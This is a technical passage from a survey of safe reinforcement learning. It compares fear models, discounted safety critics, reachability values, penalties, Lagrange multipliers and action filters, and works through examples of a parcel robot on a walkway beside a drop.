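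*Brain-SAD* gave a whole driving episode the label of its ending. *ValueFormer* (2026), which detects failures in robot tasks, identifies another problem with labelling such a long stretch before a failure. Until the robot makes its mistake, its camera images look just like those from a successful run, so marking them as failed also lowers the predictions for successful runs. *ValueFormer* instead gives the frames before the mistake the same labels as a success and lowers the labels only afterwards. If one run in five fails, a classifier trained on frames labelled by their run's ending could correctly predict a 20% chance of failure early on, but this would be a poor alarm because it would be the same for every run.

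Crude labels can still work if danger is easy to see in the state. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives every state in a 1,000-step trajectory the same label, based on whether the whole trajectory exceeded its cost budget. This turns 200 judgments into about 200,000 labelled states. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, 19.0% of the trajectories selected by a filter trained on these labels were unsafe, compared with 23.8% for a filter trained on the exact costs. The paper's proposed explanation is that safety in these environments depends mostly on a few easily separated features. Speed may be one of them. For the parcel robot, distance to the ledge would be such a feature, but a worn wheel might not show up in the state at all.

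### Practising where falls are allowed

Srinivasan and colleagues built safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL) around the recursion. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. During fine-tuning, it learns the real task, and the critic rejects actions that score above the threshold. The critic carries over to a task with a different reward because it predicts only failure.

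To use the recursion, we must choose which policy's future behaviour to predict. The replay buffer contains steps from every policy the agent has had, including unsafe early ones. Suppose the early robot fell 40% of the time after stopping a metre from the ledge, while the current one falls 2% of the time. If the buffer contains equal amounts of both, a critic trained on the recorded outcomes will estimate the risk at 21%. With a threshold of 10%, the robot would avoid stopping there, although its current risk is below the threshold. It would then no longer collect the experience that could correct the estimate.

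The old steps still show correctly where each action leads, since a step to the right ends in the same place as before, but the robot's next action may be out of date. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the policy it constrains. They collect episodes with the critic's veto switched on and keep the recent ones in a separate, smaller buffer for training the critic. During pre-training, the agent also favours actions that score just under the threshold, which provides more data near the boundary between the actions the critic allows and those it rejects.

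Their code departs from this design by taking the next action in the training target from the policy without the veto. Early in training, the critic scores almost everything as dangerous, so applying the veto to its targets would reject most safe actions. Because the target omits the veto, the trained critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then continuing without the veto, which will usually be higher than the risk with it.

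They tested SQRL in three simulated environments:

- In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal. The direct route is a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and the safe route goes around them. SQRL fell in about 1% of episodes. The other methods also learned to reach the goal, but fell more often on the way.
- A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn 0.4 m/s. It fell around 5% of the time, against roughly three times that for SAC, the underlying learning algorithm, without a safety critic. A variant raised the friction of its feet by 25% instead.
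- A five-fingered hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it half as far again. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but plain SAC did better at the task itself. Srinivasan and colleagues say the safety policy can be too cautious here.

These rates cover only fine-tuning. The quadruped also had 500,000 steps of pre-training, as many as in fine-tuning, during which it was free to fall. All the methods went through the same two phases, so the comparison between them holds, but the results don't show that the agent learned safety with few falls in total. Falls during pre-training matter little in a good simulator but a great deal on a real robot.

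In the navigation task, Srinivasan and colleagues also compared two thresholds. At 0.05, the agent took the long way round the lava, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge, consistently over several trials. The threshold therefore controls how much risk the agent takes. Its numerical value is harder to interpret because, with the task's discount of 0.65, a certain fall four steps ahead scores only 0.18. Srinivasan and colleagues show the agent's paths at the two settings but not how often it fell.

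The protection that pre-training provides can also depend on luck. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent switches to a pre-trained safety policy when it detects danger. The agent made no mistakes in three training runs with one such policy, but more than 25 with the worst. In the cart-pole task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means the switch came too late. Just before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, a sign that pre-training had barely covered those states. Continuing to train the safety policy during exploration helped.

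### Learning from sparse failure labels since 2025

Several recent methods make a warning spread backward faster. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that one-step bootstrapping is slow and passes on errors in the critic's early estimates. Their method looks ahead a random number of real steps, about 100 on average in their main setting, and relies on the critic's own estimate less often the further it looks. They report more accurate safety predictions for a humanoid robot than with one-step updates. However, their critic predicts the worst value of a graded signal, such as the robot's distance from an obstacle, and such a signal contains much more information than a record of falls.

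*CMP* (2026), a controller for robots that walk and handle objects at the same time, applies a similar idea to labels that are closer to binary. Its estimator predicts safety rather than danger, with a target of 0 at a failure and 1 if the episode runs out of time. Each earlier target is a weighted average of the estimator's prediction for the next state (20%) and the next state's target (80%). If the estimator initially predicts 1 everywhere, a single failure lowers the target ten steps earlier to 0.89. One-step bootstrapping would leave that target at 1 until repeated updates had spread the lower predictions back that far.

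A discounted critic can also be fitted without bootstrapping. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, train agents to reach goals when the only safety information is that a failure ends the episode. For each stored state and action, they draw a random number of steps H, where H = h has probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), and record whether the agent survived beyond H. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels learns what they call the *survival mass*, the probability of outlasting the random horizon. One minus the survival mass is E[γ^(T−1)], which is the safety critic's score divided by γ.

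This avoids errors from the critic's own predictions, but the critic can no longer connect different episodes. If H extends past the end of an episode that stopped at its time limit, Li and colleagues count the agent as having survived. With their discount of 0.99, this happens for about 60% of the horizons drawn 50 steps before the limit, so estimates based on late states will be too optimistic if the agent was about to fall.

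In all 12 simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, their agents spent at least as long at the goal as the baseline did, and in nine they spent clearly longer. Because the baseline discarded information about how much of the future each failure cut off, the result is good evidence for using failure signals but doesn't show that classification beats bootstrapping.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a fixed horizon instead. Its critic learns much as a fear model does. It classifies states by whether the episode ends within the next H steps, and a fixed share of every batch comes from a separate buffer of unsafe examples. As in Lipton's design, the buffer guards against forgetting. An added training term stops the scores of safe states from dropping too quickly between steps, which provides some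 of the consistency that bootstrapping enforces.

Ju and colleagues report fewer catastrophic failures for a simulated four-legged robot facing pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground. In their tests, longer horizons gave better warning of delayed failures but made training harder and could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

*SAC-Loco* (2025) labels a four-legged robot's state dangerous only if a recovery policy starting from that state fails to save the robot. It stores the last 150 steps before each fall and trains the recovery policy from those states. It then restarts the simulation from each one to test whether the policy can prevent a fall. States early in the run-up are therefore no longer labelled dangerous just because a fall came later. This method needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and the labels apply only to that recovery policy.

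Low and Kumar address a harder case, in which a person says only whether a whole trajectory was safe and doesn't reveal the costs or the budget. Their model, TraCeS, writes the probability that a trajectory is safe as a product of scores, one for each step. A harmless step scores close to 1, and a step that makes the trajectory much less likely to be safe scores close to 0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a standard constrained learner can treat the logarithms of the scores as costs.

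On average, the resulting policies stayed under the hidden budget of 25 in all 12 tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the average cost was 17.1, against 284.2 for a simpler model designed to learn the costs and the budget directly. The margins were sometimes thin. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the average cost was 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 between training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the budget. In HalfCheetah, the agent earned about a fifth less reward than one given the true costs. The method also needed thousands of labelled trajectories per task, on top of pre-training on existing data.

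TraCeS assigns most of the blame to the steps just after the total cost passes 25, where the label changes, rather than to the earlier steps that led the agent there. A critic still has to propagate the risk estimate back to those earlier steps.

Binary safety signals remain difficult even for recent methods. *COP-Q* (2026) uses differences between several critics' estimates to prioritize safety over reward. When the safety signal showed only whether the robot was still upright, the critics' estimates became nearly identical and the method lost its advantage over a standard pair of critics. Training also became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid.

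## Whether the two estimates are the same quantity

The fear model of Lipton and colleagues and the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues both estimate something about T, the number of steps until the agent first fails. One expression covers both:

D(s) = E[ Σ γ^t · 1(T = t) ], with t running from 0 to h

The term 1(T = t) is 1 if the first failure comes at step t and 0 otherwise. An episode has at most one first failure, so at most one term of the sum is nonzero. The horizon h sets how many steps ahead the estimate covers, and γ sets how much a later failure counts. The expectation is for an agent that follows some policy π from s onwards.

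For an ideal fear model, with unlimited data from a single policy, the horizon h is the fear radius k and γ is 1, so D(s) is the probability of failing within k steps. For a safety critic, h is infinite and γ is below 1, which gives E[γ^T]. With an infinite horizon and γ = 1, both become the probability of ever failing.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related function, the constraint decay function, which equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the first violation. They distinguish it from a safety critic because it is meant for deterministic systems, while the critic estimates a probability in stochastic ones. The two differ only in purpose, because they share the same recursion and E[γ^T] equals γ^N in a deterministic system.

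### A walkway with five positions

Suppose the parcel robot is on a narrow walkway. Position 0 is the drop, position 4 is a fenced platform that it never leaves, and from positions 1, 2 and 3 it steps left or right with equal probability. The expression then gives these values:

| Quantity | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever failing (h infinite, γ = 1) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
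| Ideal fear model, radius 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ideal fear model, radius 10 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Safety critic, γ = 0.9 | 0.603 | 0.340 | 0.153 |

The second row can be worked out by counting. From position 1, the robot falls at once half the time, and if it steps right it can't get back to the drop in the one remaining step. From position 2, it falls only if it steps left twice, which has probability 0.25. From position 3, it can't reach the drop in two steps.

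The critic's row comes from three equations, one per position:

v1 = 0.9 · (0.5 + 0.5 · v2)

v2 = 0.9 · (0.5 · v1 + 0.5 · v3)

v3 = 0.9 · 0.5 · v2

Substituting the first and third into the second gives v2 = 0.2025 / 0.595, or about 0.340, and the other two values follow.

The critic's score is a weighted average of ideal fear models of every radius, where radius k has weight (1 − γ)γ^k. A failure at step T counts in every fear model with a radius of T or more, and the weights of those radii add up to γ^T. With γ = 0.9, the average radius is 9.

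An average over all radii can rank states differently from any single radius. Suppose the robot is certain to fall in exactly 11 steps from state A, while from state B it has a 20% chance of falling at the next step and is safe afterwards. A fear model with radius 5 gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.20. A critic with γ = 0.9 gives A 0.31 and B 0.18. Because the two estimates rank A and B in opposite orders, no rescaling can turn one into the other.

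The training method matters less than one would expect from the names, because a classifier can learn a critic's discounted score and a recursion can learn a fear score. In that recursion, a state's radius k score depends on its successors' radius k − 1 scores, because one step has already been taken. At position 3 with radius 2, the correct score is half of position 2's radius 1 score, which gives 0. Using position 2's radius 2 score instead would give 0.125. A bootstrapped fear model therefore needs a separate function for each radius up to k, whereas the critic's equation involves only the critic itself. Chen and colleagues train networks for a single safety value both on labels from whole trajectories and on bootstrapped targets. They use the first method only as a baseline for evaluation, because labels from partial trajectories would be biased.

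With respect to horizon and discount, the ideal fear model and the safety critic are the same formula with different settings. They give equal numbers if the fear radius covers the whole episode and the critic doesn't discount, but people rarely choose either setting.

### Whose behaviour the number describes

If the policy changes so that the robot always steps right, away from the drop, every number in the table becomes 0, even though the walkway is the same. Real fear models and critics differ far more in the policy their estimates depend on than in their horizons.

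Lipton and colleagues formally define a danger state only by the number of steps to a catastrophe, regardless of the policy, in effect assuming the worst one. With a suitable radius, positions 1 and 2 therefore stay dangerous however well the robot behaves.

For random environments, a footnote replaces the number of steps with the minimum mean passing time, the average time to get from one state to the other. This doesn't work well on the walkway if gusts of wind, rather than the robot's own choices, push it left or right. In a quarter of cases, a robot starting from position 1 never reaches the drop, so the mean passing time is infinite. Taken literally, the footnote would exclude position 1 from the danger zone, although the robot has an even chance of falling at the next step.

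The labels, by contrast, mix the outcomes of every policy the agent has followed. Suppose half the recorded visits to each position come from the early random robot and half from the later one that always steps right. The robot failed within two steps after 25% of all visits to position 1 and 12.5% of visits to position 2. A fear model with radius 2 learns roughly these frequencies, leaving aside the effect of its half-and-half batches, even though the current robot's true risk is 0.

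The caution that the fear model retains from stale data is partly intended, because a score that fell to zero as soon as the robot behaved well would no longer protect against forgetting. But stale data also make a critic more pessimistic, which is why Srinivasan and colleagues collect fresh episodes for theirs.

A critic can avoid the dilemma in principle if its target takes the next action from the *current* policy, as in the critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues. It can then learn from a fall recorded a year ago that stepping left from position 1 ends at the drop, without assuming that the robot still steps left. A fear label records only that a state came shortly before a fall, so it can't separate where an action leads from what the robot used to do. However, once the robot always steps right, a critic trained only on recent episodes has no data on what happens after a step left from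 position 1, and its network can forget the danger for the same reason that a DQN does.

A critic that follows the current policy also has a target that changes whenever the policy does. In *Recovery RL*, the critic evaluates a combination of the task policy and the recovery policy, and its scores determine which of them acts. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar loop in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, where a safety value caps the task value and also evaluates the resulting policy. They note that a tiny change in the Q-values can change which action is best. On the walkway, if left and right have almost equal Q-values everywhere, a small update can turn a robot that never falls into one that always does, and the correct safety values jump from 0 to 1. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the task value,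 so that it can keep up with the policy.

For this component, the two estimates are different quantities. They agree only if all the data come from the agent's current policy.

### Comparing two actions

The fear model takes only a state as input, so its score at position 2 is 0.25 whichever way the robot steps next. A critic scores the two steps separately. For the random robot with γ = 0.9, stepping left from position 2 scores 0.54 and stepping right scores 0.14. Their average is the 0.34 in the table.

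Lipton's agent has no model that predicts where each step leads, so it can't rank left and right by their fear scores. Its Q-network learns which actions lead into danger through the penalties, but each Q-value combines that danger with the expected reward. If left has a lower Q-value than right, left may be riskier or may just have fewer parcels.

The published designs differ in this way, but the difference is easy to remove. One could attach each danger label to a state and the action the agent took there, and the classifier would then score actions too.

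### Paying for the same danger more than once

The penalised Q-learner subtracts λF(s′) at every ordinary step and λ at the last one. Suppose F is 1 at positions 1 and 2, and the robot walks straight from position 3 to the drop. The learner subtracts λ when the robot enters position 2, again when it enters position 1, and again when it falls, so it penalises one failure three times.

A near miss can incur the same total penalty as a fall. If the robot walks from 3 to 2 to 1, turns round, and goes back through 2 and 3 to the fenced platform, it enters position 2 twice and position 1 once. Its total penalty is 3λ, although it never falls. By contrast, a cost of 1 at the first failure would apply only to the walk that ends in a fall.

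The repeated counting does less harm if F gives accurate probabilities. With the radius 2 scores in the table, the random robot starting from position 3 receives an average penalty of 0.50λ for passing through danger and 0.25λ for falls. It falls in a quarter of episodes, so the total of 0.75λ equals a plain penalty of 3λ per fall. The same reasoning applies whenever there is no discount and the robot starts outside the danger zone. Each fall has k states just before it, and an accurate fear model spreads the penalty for those states over all the visits that could have led to a fall. The expected total is therefore (k + 1) · λ · (probability of falling).

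In that ideal case, fear changes the total just as a larger penalty for falling would, and its benefit is that the agent receives part of the penalty earlier. The equality holds only for the policy that F describes, but the Q-learner keeps F fixed while it looks for a better policy. A robot that has learned to walk from position 1 straight to the platform still receives a penalty of 0.25λ for passing position 2, although its risk is now zero.

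The fear model isn't a cost value function, but the Q-learner builds one from it by learning the expected sum of all future fear. Lipton and colleagues treat fear this way in their second proof, combining it with the reward at each step. The cost in this value function is F, whereas a safety critic's cost is failure. A designer could set a budget on the sum, but the budget would limit time spent in danger rather than the number of falls.

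### Whether any policy could still avoid failure

All the numbers so far depend on what the agent will do or used to do. A designer may also want to know whether the agent *could* still save itself. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at up to 10 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 20 metres to stop, so it can still avoid a crash from 25 metres away, but no action can prevent one from 15 metres.

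The same example shows why a short fear radius can be useless. The car covers 2 metres in each 0.1-second time step. If the training data come from a driver who never brakes, a fear radius of 5 steps labels only the last 10 metres, where the crash is already certain. The radius has to exceed 10 steps to label any state where braking would work. The Cart-Pole runs that did badly with a short radius had the same problem.

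Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, write an equation for this best case. They assume that each action has a single, certain result. Their function b*(s, a) is 0 if some policy can avoid failure for ever after taking action a in state s, and 1 if none can:

b*(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · min b*(s′, a′)

I(s) is the failure indicator, as in Srinivasan's recursion, but this recursion has no discount and takes the minimum over the next actions instead of the average over the policy's actions. If the parcel robot controls its own steps on the walkway, the only fatal choice outside the drop is a step left from position 1. Every other choice scores 0, even for a robot that currently falls from position 1 in 75% of cases.

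With a discount below 1, the update defined by a value equation is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two different guesses closer together. Repeated updates therefore converge to the equation's only solution from any starting point. Without the discount, Castellano's equation can have several solutions, including spurious ones, as can the undiscounted critic's recursion when episodes never end.

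One solution of the equation is 1 everywhere. If every next action scores 1, the current one does too, so the equation holds even though the robot can easily reach the platform. If a network starts with these values, training it on the equation won't correct them.

The walkway has exactly two other solutions. The correct one marks positions 1 to 4 as safe. The other marks positions 1 to 3 as safe and the fenced platform as doomed. This second solution is consistent because the robot never leaves the platform, so the platform's score depends only on itself. It is harmless, since a robot that follows it can move between positions 2 and 3 for ever. This agrees with the main theorem of Castellano and colleagues. In every solution except the spurious one, the agent can stay inside the set marked safe without failing, and no path leads into that set from outside. The theorem doesn't guarantee that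 the set is the largest possible.

Castellano and colleagues give their network states and actions already known to be safe, such as those near a resting position, to keep it away from the spurious solution. The network is a classifier whose labels come from the equation. The agent tries actions that the network classifies as safe, the algorithm recomputes the danger labels from the network's predictions, and training continues until predictions and labels agree on all the data.

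They tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. Over five runs, their method failed less often during training than an earlier reachability method with a discount of 0.9999. After training, the earlier method was fully safe only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small problem, and the known safe data may account for some of the advantage.

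### Margins and what a discount does to them

The earlier method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that deals with the same best case. It replaces the failure indicator with a margin g(s), for instance the distance to the edge in metres, which turns negative after a fall. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible:

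V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the robot's actions, and a positive value means that the robot can stay safe. Replacing g(s) with −I(s) makes V(s) the binary answer with its sign reversed, so Castellano's equation is a special case of reachability.

This value is easy to confuse with the value for a particular policy. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) defines both. The value for a particular policy shows that the policy satisfies the constraint when starting from a given state, while this value shows only that some policy does. Rao and colleagues express the same point with sets. The states from which a given policy stays safe always lie within the *viability kernel*, which is the set of states from which some policy can stay safe. For the random robot on the walkway, the first set contains only the platform, while the kernel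 contains positions 1 to 4.

The undiscounted margin equation isn't a contraction either. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues changed it to:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this version is a contraction, so ordinary value learning converges to its single solution. The solution approaches the true margin as γ approaches 1, but it can have the wrong sign when γ is below 1.

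Suppose the robot is sliding towards the edge at one metre per step and nothing can stop it. If the margin after the fall is −1, the true value is −1 at every distance from the edge. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives −0.80 at one metre, −0.52 at two, −0.17 at three and +0.25 at four. A robot four metres away therefore counts as safe even though it is certain to fall. With γ = 0.99, the sign is wrong only from 14 metres onwards.

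The error in a discounted failure probability is less severe, since the estimate shrinks as the failure gets further away but never reaches zero for a doomed robot. Castellano and colleagues object to discounting in both kinds of critic because it makes the critics less accurate. A designer can raise the safety threshold to compensate, but Castellano and colleagues see no straightforward rule for how strict it must be at a given discount.

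Other researchers keep the contraction and try to reduce the distortion that discounting causes. A common approach is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen and colleagues object that a single number then controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result. Their multi-step method uses a separate parameter for each. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) redesigns the discounted equation so that it remains a contraction and keeps its reachability meaning.

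### When luck matters as well as choice

When chance affects the outcome, even the best case can be defined in two ways. If wind moves the robot along the walkway and the robot has no control, a fall is possible but not certain from each of the three middle positions. A yes-or-no answer must therefore mean either that, whatever the agent does, failure is possible or that it is certain.

Margins have a related problem when transitions are random, because the safety equation of Rao and colleagues averages the values of the possible next states. If the agent is equally likely to end at a margin of −1 or +5, the average is +2, so the value can be positive even when the risk of falling is 50%.

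In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use a probability instead of a yes or no. They give a reward of −1 for a patient's death and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and learn the value of each treatment assuming the best possible treatment afterwards. With the sign reversed, this value is the *minimum* probability of death after that treatment. It equals 1 for every available treatment exactly when the patient is in a dead-end, a state from which death is certain whatever the doctors do.

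They split the minimum risk into three parts: the chance that the treatment leads straight to death, that it leads into a dead-end, and that the patient later dies through bad luck despite the best care. On the windy walkway, position 1 has a 0.50 chance of an immediate fall, no chance of a dead-end and a 0.25 chance of later bad luck, for the total of 0.75 in the table. The walkway offers no choices, so the minimum risk equals the actual risk.

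In intensive care, doctors do have choices, so the two estimates can differ. Fatemi and colleagues trained their networks on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The networks estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. A fear model trained on the same records would estimate how often patients in a similar state died soon afterwards under the care that doctors usually gave, but not whether another treatment would have been safer. However, the minimum risk is harder to learn than the usual risk because it depends on treatments that doctors may rarely have tried, and Fatemi and colleagues accept that some error is inevitable with such data.

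## How the estimate changes behaviour: penalties, constraints, filters and recovery policies

To compare the ways of using a danger estimate, suppose the parcel robot has an accurate estimate of its probability of falling, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the use alone. Designers mostly choose one of these four:

| Use | What the designer sets | What happens to a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
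| Fixed penalty | a penalty weight | It loses value during learning, so the agent gradually stops choosing it |
| Lagrange multiplier | a cost budget | The same, but the weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under |
| Action filter | a threshold | The filter blocks it and takes another action from the same policy |
| Recovery policy | a threshold | A second policy chooses the action instead |

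With a penalty or a multiplier, the agent avoids a dangerous action only after learning has changed its policy. A filter or a recovery policy acts at every step, including during training, even if the task policy is still bad.

### When a penalty equals a constraint

The link between the first two uses is the *Lagrangian* of the constrained problem:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J − λJ_C, the objective of an agent with a fixed penalty of λ. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L for a given λ. A policy within the budget has J_C ≤ d, so when λ ≥ 0 its L is at least as high as its return J. This makes g(λ) an upper bound on the best return within the budget. The lowest g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the tightest of these bounds, and the difference between it and the best return within the budget is the *duality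 gap*.

The duality gap is zero if the agent may randomise. Suppose we plot each policy as a point, with failure rate on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The agent can choose between two policies at random before each episode, so every point on the line between them is also achievable, and the upper edge of the plot has no dips. A straight line can therefore touch this edge at the budget without crossing it. The line's slope is the multiplier λ*, and every policy on the line maximises J − λ*J_C. At least one policy has to be strictly under budget, or the line might be vertical. This result goes back to Altman's work on constrained MDPs, and Paternain and colleagues studied it for reinforcement learning in 2019.

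However, a zero gap doesn't mean that an agent with the right penalty will meet the budget. Take a safe policy that earns 5 and never fails, a risky one that earns 10 and fails in 20% of episodes, and a budget of 10%. The best solution is to use each policy half the time, which earns 7.5 and fails in exactly 10% of episodes. A fixed penalty gives these scores:

| Penalty per failure | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better policy | Upper bound g |
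|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | risky | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | risky | 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | neither | 7.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 4 | safe | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7.5, so the gap is zero. But the agent picks the risky policy below 25 and the safe one above 25. At exactly 25, both policies and every mix of them score 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even mix. If the agent can't randomise, the best it can do within the budget is 5, and the duality gap is 2.5.

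This problem arises because the trade-off between the two policies is a straight line. Suppose instead that the robot can work at any distance from the ledge, and that a policy with failure rate p, up to 20%, has a return of 5 + 50p − 125p². The two ends are the same as before, but the line between them is now curved. A penalty of 25 makes p = 0.1 the single best choice, with a return of 8.75. Penalties of 20 and 30 lead to failure rates of 12% and 8%, so a small error in the penalty causes only a small error in the failure rate. A penalty and a budget can therefore select the same policy here. To choose that penalty, the designer still has to know the curve's slope at the budget, which is rarely known before training.

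Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, use a penalty that works even on the straight line. It applies only to the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. In the example, a weight of 30 on this excess gives 5 for the safe policy, 7.5 for the even mix and 7 for the risky policy. With a weight of 100, the risky policy drops to 0 and the mix stays at 7.5. Any weight above 25 selects the mix, so the designer only has to choose a large enough number. However, the penalty depends on the failure rate, and a single episode only shows whether the agent fell, so the agent needs an estimate of the rate, such as a critic's.

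Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, when the limit applies in every state, the penalised problem has the same optimum as the constrained one if the penalty weight is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. They can't compute that multiplier in practice, so they use a weight of 5 for all their tasks. In a test on one task, the results hardly changed once the weight was large enough.

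A plain penalty per failure can also be enough if the designer wants as few failures as possible rather than a set number. Tasse and colleagues argue for such a penalty in *ROSARL*. In the example, any penalty above 25 selects the safe policy. In general, for each riskier policy, the penalty must exceed that policy's extra return divided by its extra failure rate. A third policy that earns 6 and fails once in 1,000 episodes would raise the minimum from 25 to 1,000. The required penalty therefore depends on the policies that are almost as safe as the safest one, and a designer is unlikely to know them in advance. If the designer would accept a 10% failure rate, using this penalty also gives up 2.5 points of return.

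Thananjeyan and colleagues included a fixed penalty per violation among the baselines for their recovery method because it is simple and surprisingly effective. The best penalty they found varied by a factor of 150 across tasks, from 20 in a maze with camera images to 3,000 in a simple navigation task, so a penalty tuned for one task can be far off for another.

### Adjusting the weight during training

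With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer sets the budget and the algorithm searches for the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (failure rate − d))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose λ starts at 20, η is 20, and the two-policy robot always adopts the better policy for the current λ. It starts with the risky policy, which fails 20% of the time and is over budget by 0.1, so λ rises by 2. The risky policy is still better at 22 and 24. At 26 the robot switches to the safe policy, which never fails, so λ falls back to 24. The robot then alternates between the two policies.

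Over these rounds, the robot on average fails 10% of the time and earns 7.5, as it should. But when training stops, only the last policy is deployed, and it fails either 20% of the time or never. Real agents change their policies more gradually, so the swings are less regular, but Zhang and colleagues still saw oscillating learning curves. They found that a high learning rate for the multiplier could ruin performance, and recommend keeping it far below the policy's learning rate.

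The multiplier's starting value also matters. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that it strongly affected their Lagrangian baselines, and they ended up with values from 10 to 5,000. A self-adjusting multiplier should in principle make this tuning unnecessary, but training may end, or many falls may happen, before it reaches the right value.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that a multiplier reacts only after a violation and then lags behind. Their method adds a *barrier*, a penalty that starts while the agent is still under budget and gets steeper as the expected cost approaches the budget. If g is the expected cost minus the budget, the barrier is −(1/τ) · log(−g) up to a point just below g = 0, then continues as a straight line with slope τ.

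Because the barrier is curved, it also removes the indifference in the two-policy example. With τ = 50, the best mix fails in 9.92% of episodes and earns 7.48. The shortfall of 0.02 equals 1/τ, which is the paper's bound on the duality gap for one constraint, leaving aside an added exploration bonus. With τ = 10, the penalty's slope never exceeds 10, but the example needs a slope of 25, so the robot would pick the risky policy and ignore the budget. The choice of τ therefore still depends on the task.

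They also claim that their method has fewer total violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without limit. This can't be true in general, because if the budget is so loose that no policy exceeds it, neither method has any violations.

A fear score can also be the cost in a constraint. Lipton and colleagues penalised fear with a fixed weight, but FNI-RL, the driving method of He and colleagues, constrains it, and so does the "feariosity" system for ground vehicles. The limit is then in units of fear, which in FNI-RL combines anticipated harm with uncertainty, so a limit of 0.1 wouldn't mean that one drive in ten may end in a crash. The designer has to pick a fear limit instead of a penalty weight, and the limit may be just as hard to interpret.

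### Blocking dangerous actions

At each step, the SQRL filter of Srinivasan and colleagues samples several actions from the agent's policy and discards those that the critic scores above a threshold. It then draws one of the rest, favouring actions that the policy rated more likely. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest score, so the threshold is not a hard limit. For example, a robot that is already sliding and whose sampled actions score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 will take the last one, even if the threshold is 0.1. In the SQRL experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn reward for the rest of the episode.

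A filter applies its limit to every decision, while a budget applies to the average over episodes. In the two-policy example, the risky policy has a 20% failure rate, so a filter with a threshold of 10% blocks it every time and the robot earns 5 instead of 7.5. The filter is safer for people under the ledge because the robot can't offset a high-risk day with a low-risk one.

This comparison assumes a critic without discounting. With a discount factor γ, every action can pass the filter while the total risk grows far above the threshold. Suppose the robot has the same small chance h of falling at every step. The critic's score is γh / (1 − γ(1 − h)). With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, an h of about 4.8% gives a score just under the default threshold of 0.1. Every action would pass the filter, but the robot would have about a 77% chance of falling within 30 steps.

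A filter also works only if the policy proposes at least one acceptable action. If only 2% of the policy's proposals are safe, 100 samples will contain no safe action about 13% of the time. This is presumably why SQRL combines the filter with a Lagrange multiplier during fine-tuning. The multiplier pushes the unfiltered policy towards actions that will pass the filter, and the filter rejects any that don't.

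One of SQRL's baselines is the closest test of whether it matters if the same critic's score is used as a penalty or as a limit. Following Geibel and Wysotzki, Srinivasan and colleagues took the pre-trained SQRL policy and used the critic's risk estimate as a penalty on the agent's value estimates. In the navigation task with the lava pits, this agent was less safe than SQRL while learning, but they don't give its failure rate in their text, so the size of the difference is unclear. The comparison also doesn't isolate penalties from constraints, because the penalty's weight was itself a Lagrange multiplier and SQRL used a filter in addition to its constraint. The result therefore supports filtering more than it supports constraints over penalties.

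### Correcting actions instead of rejecting them

If the actions are continuous, such as motor speeds, the agent can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one instead of searching for another proposal. This replacement is called a *projection*. Suppose the highest safe speed towards the ledge is 0.3 m/s. If the robot proposes 0.8 m/s, the projection lowers it to 0.3 m/s.

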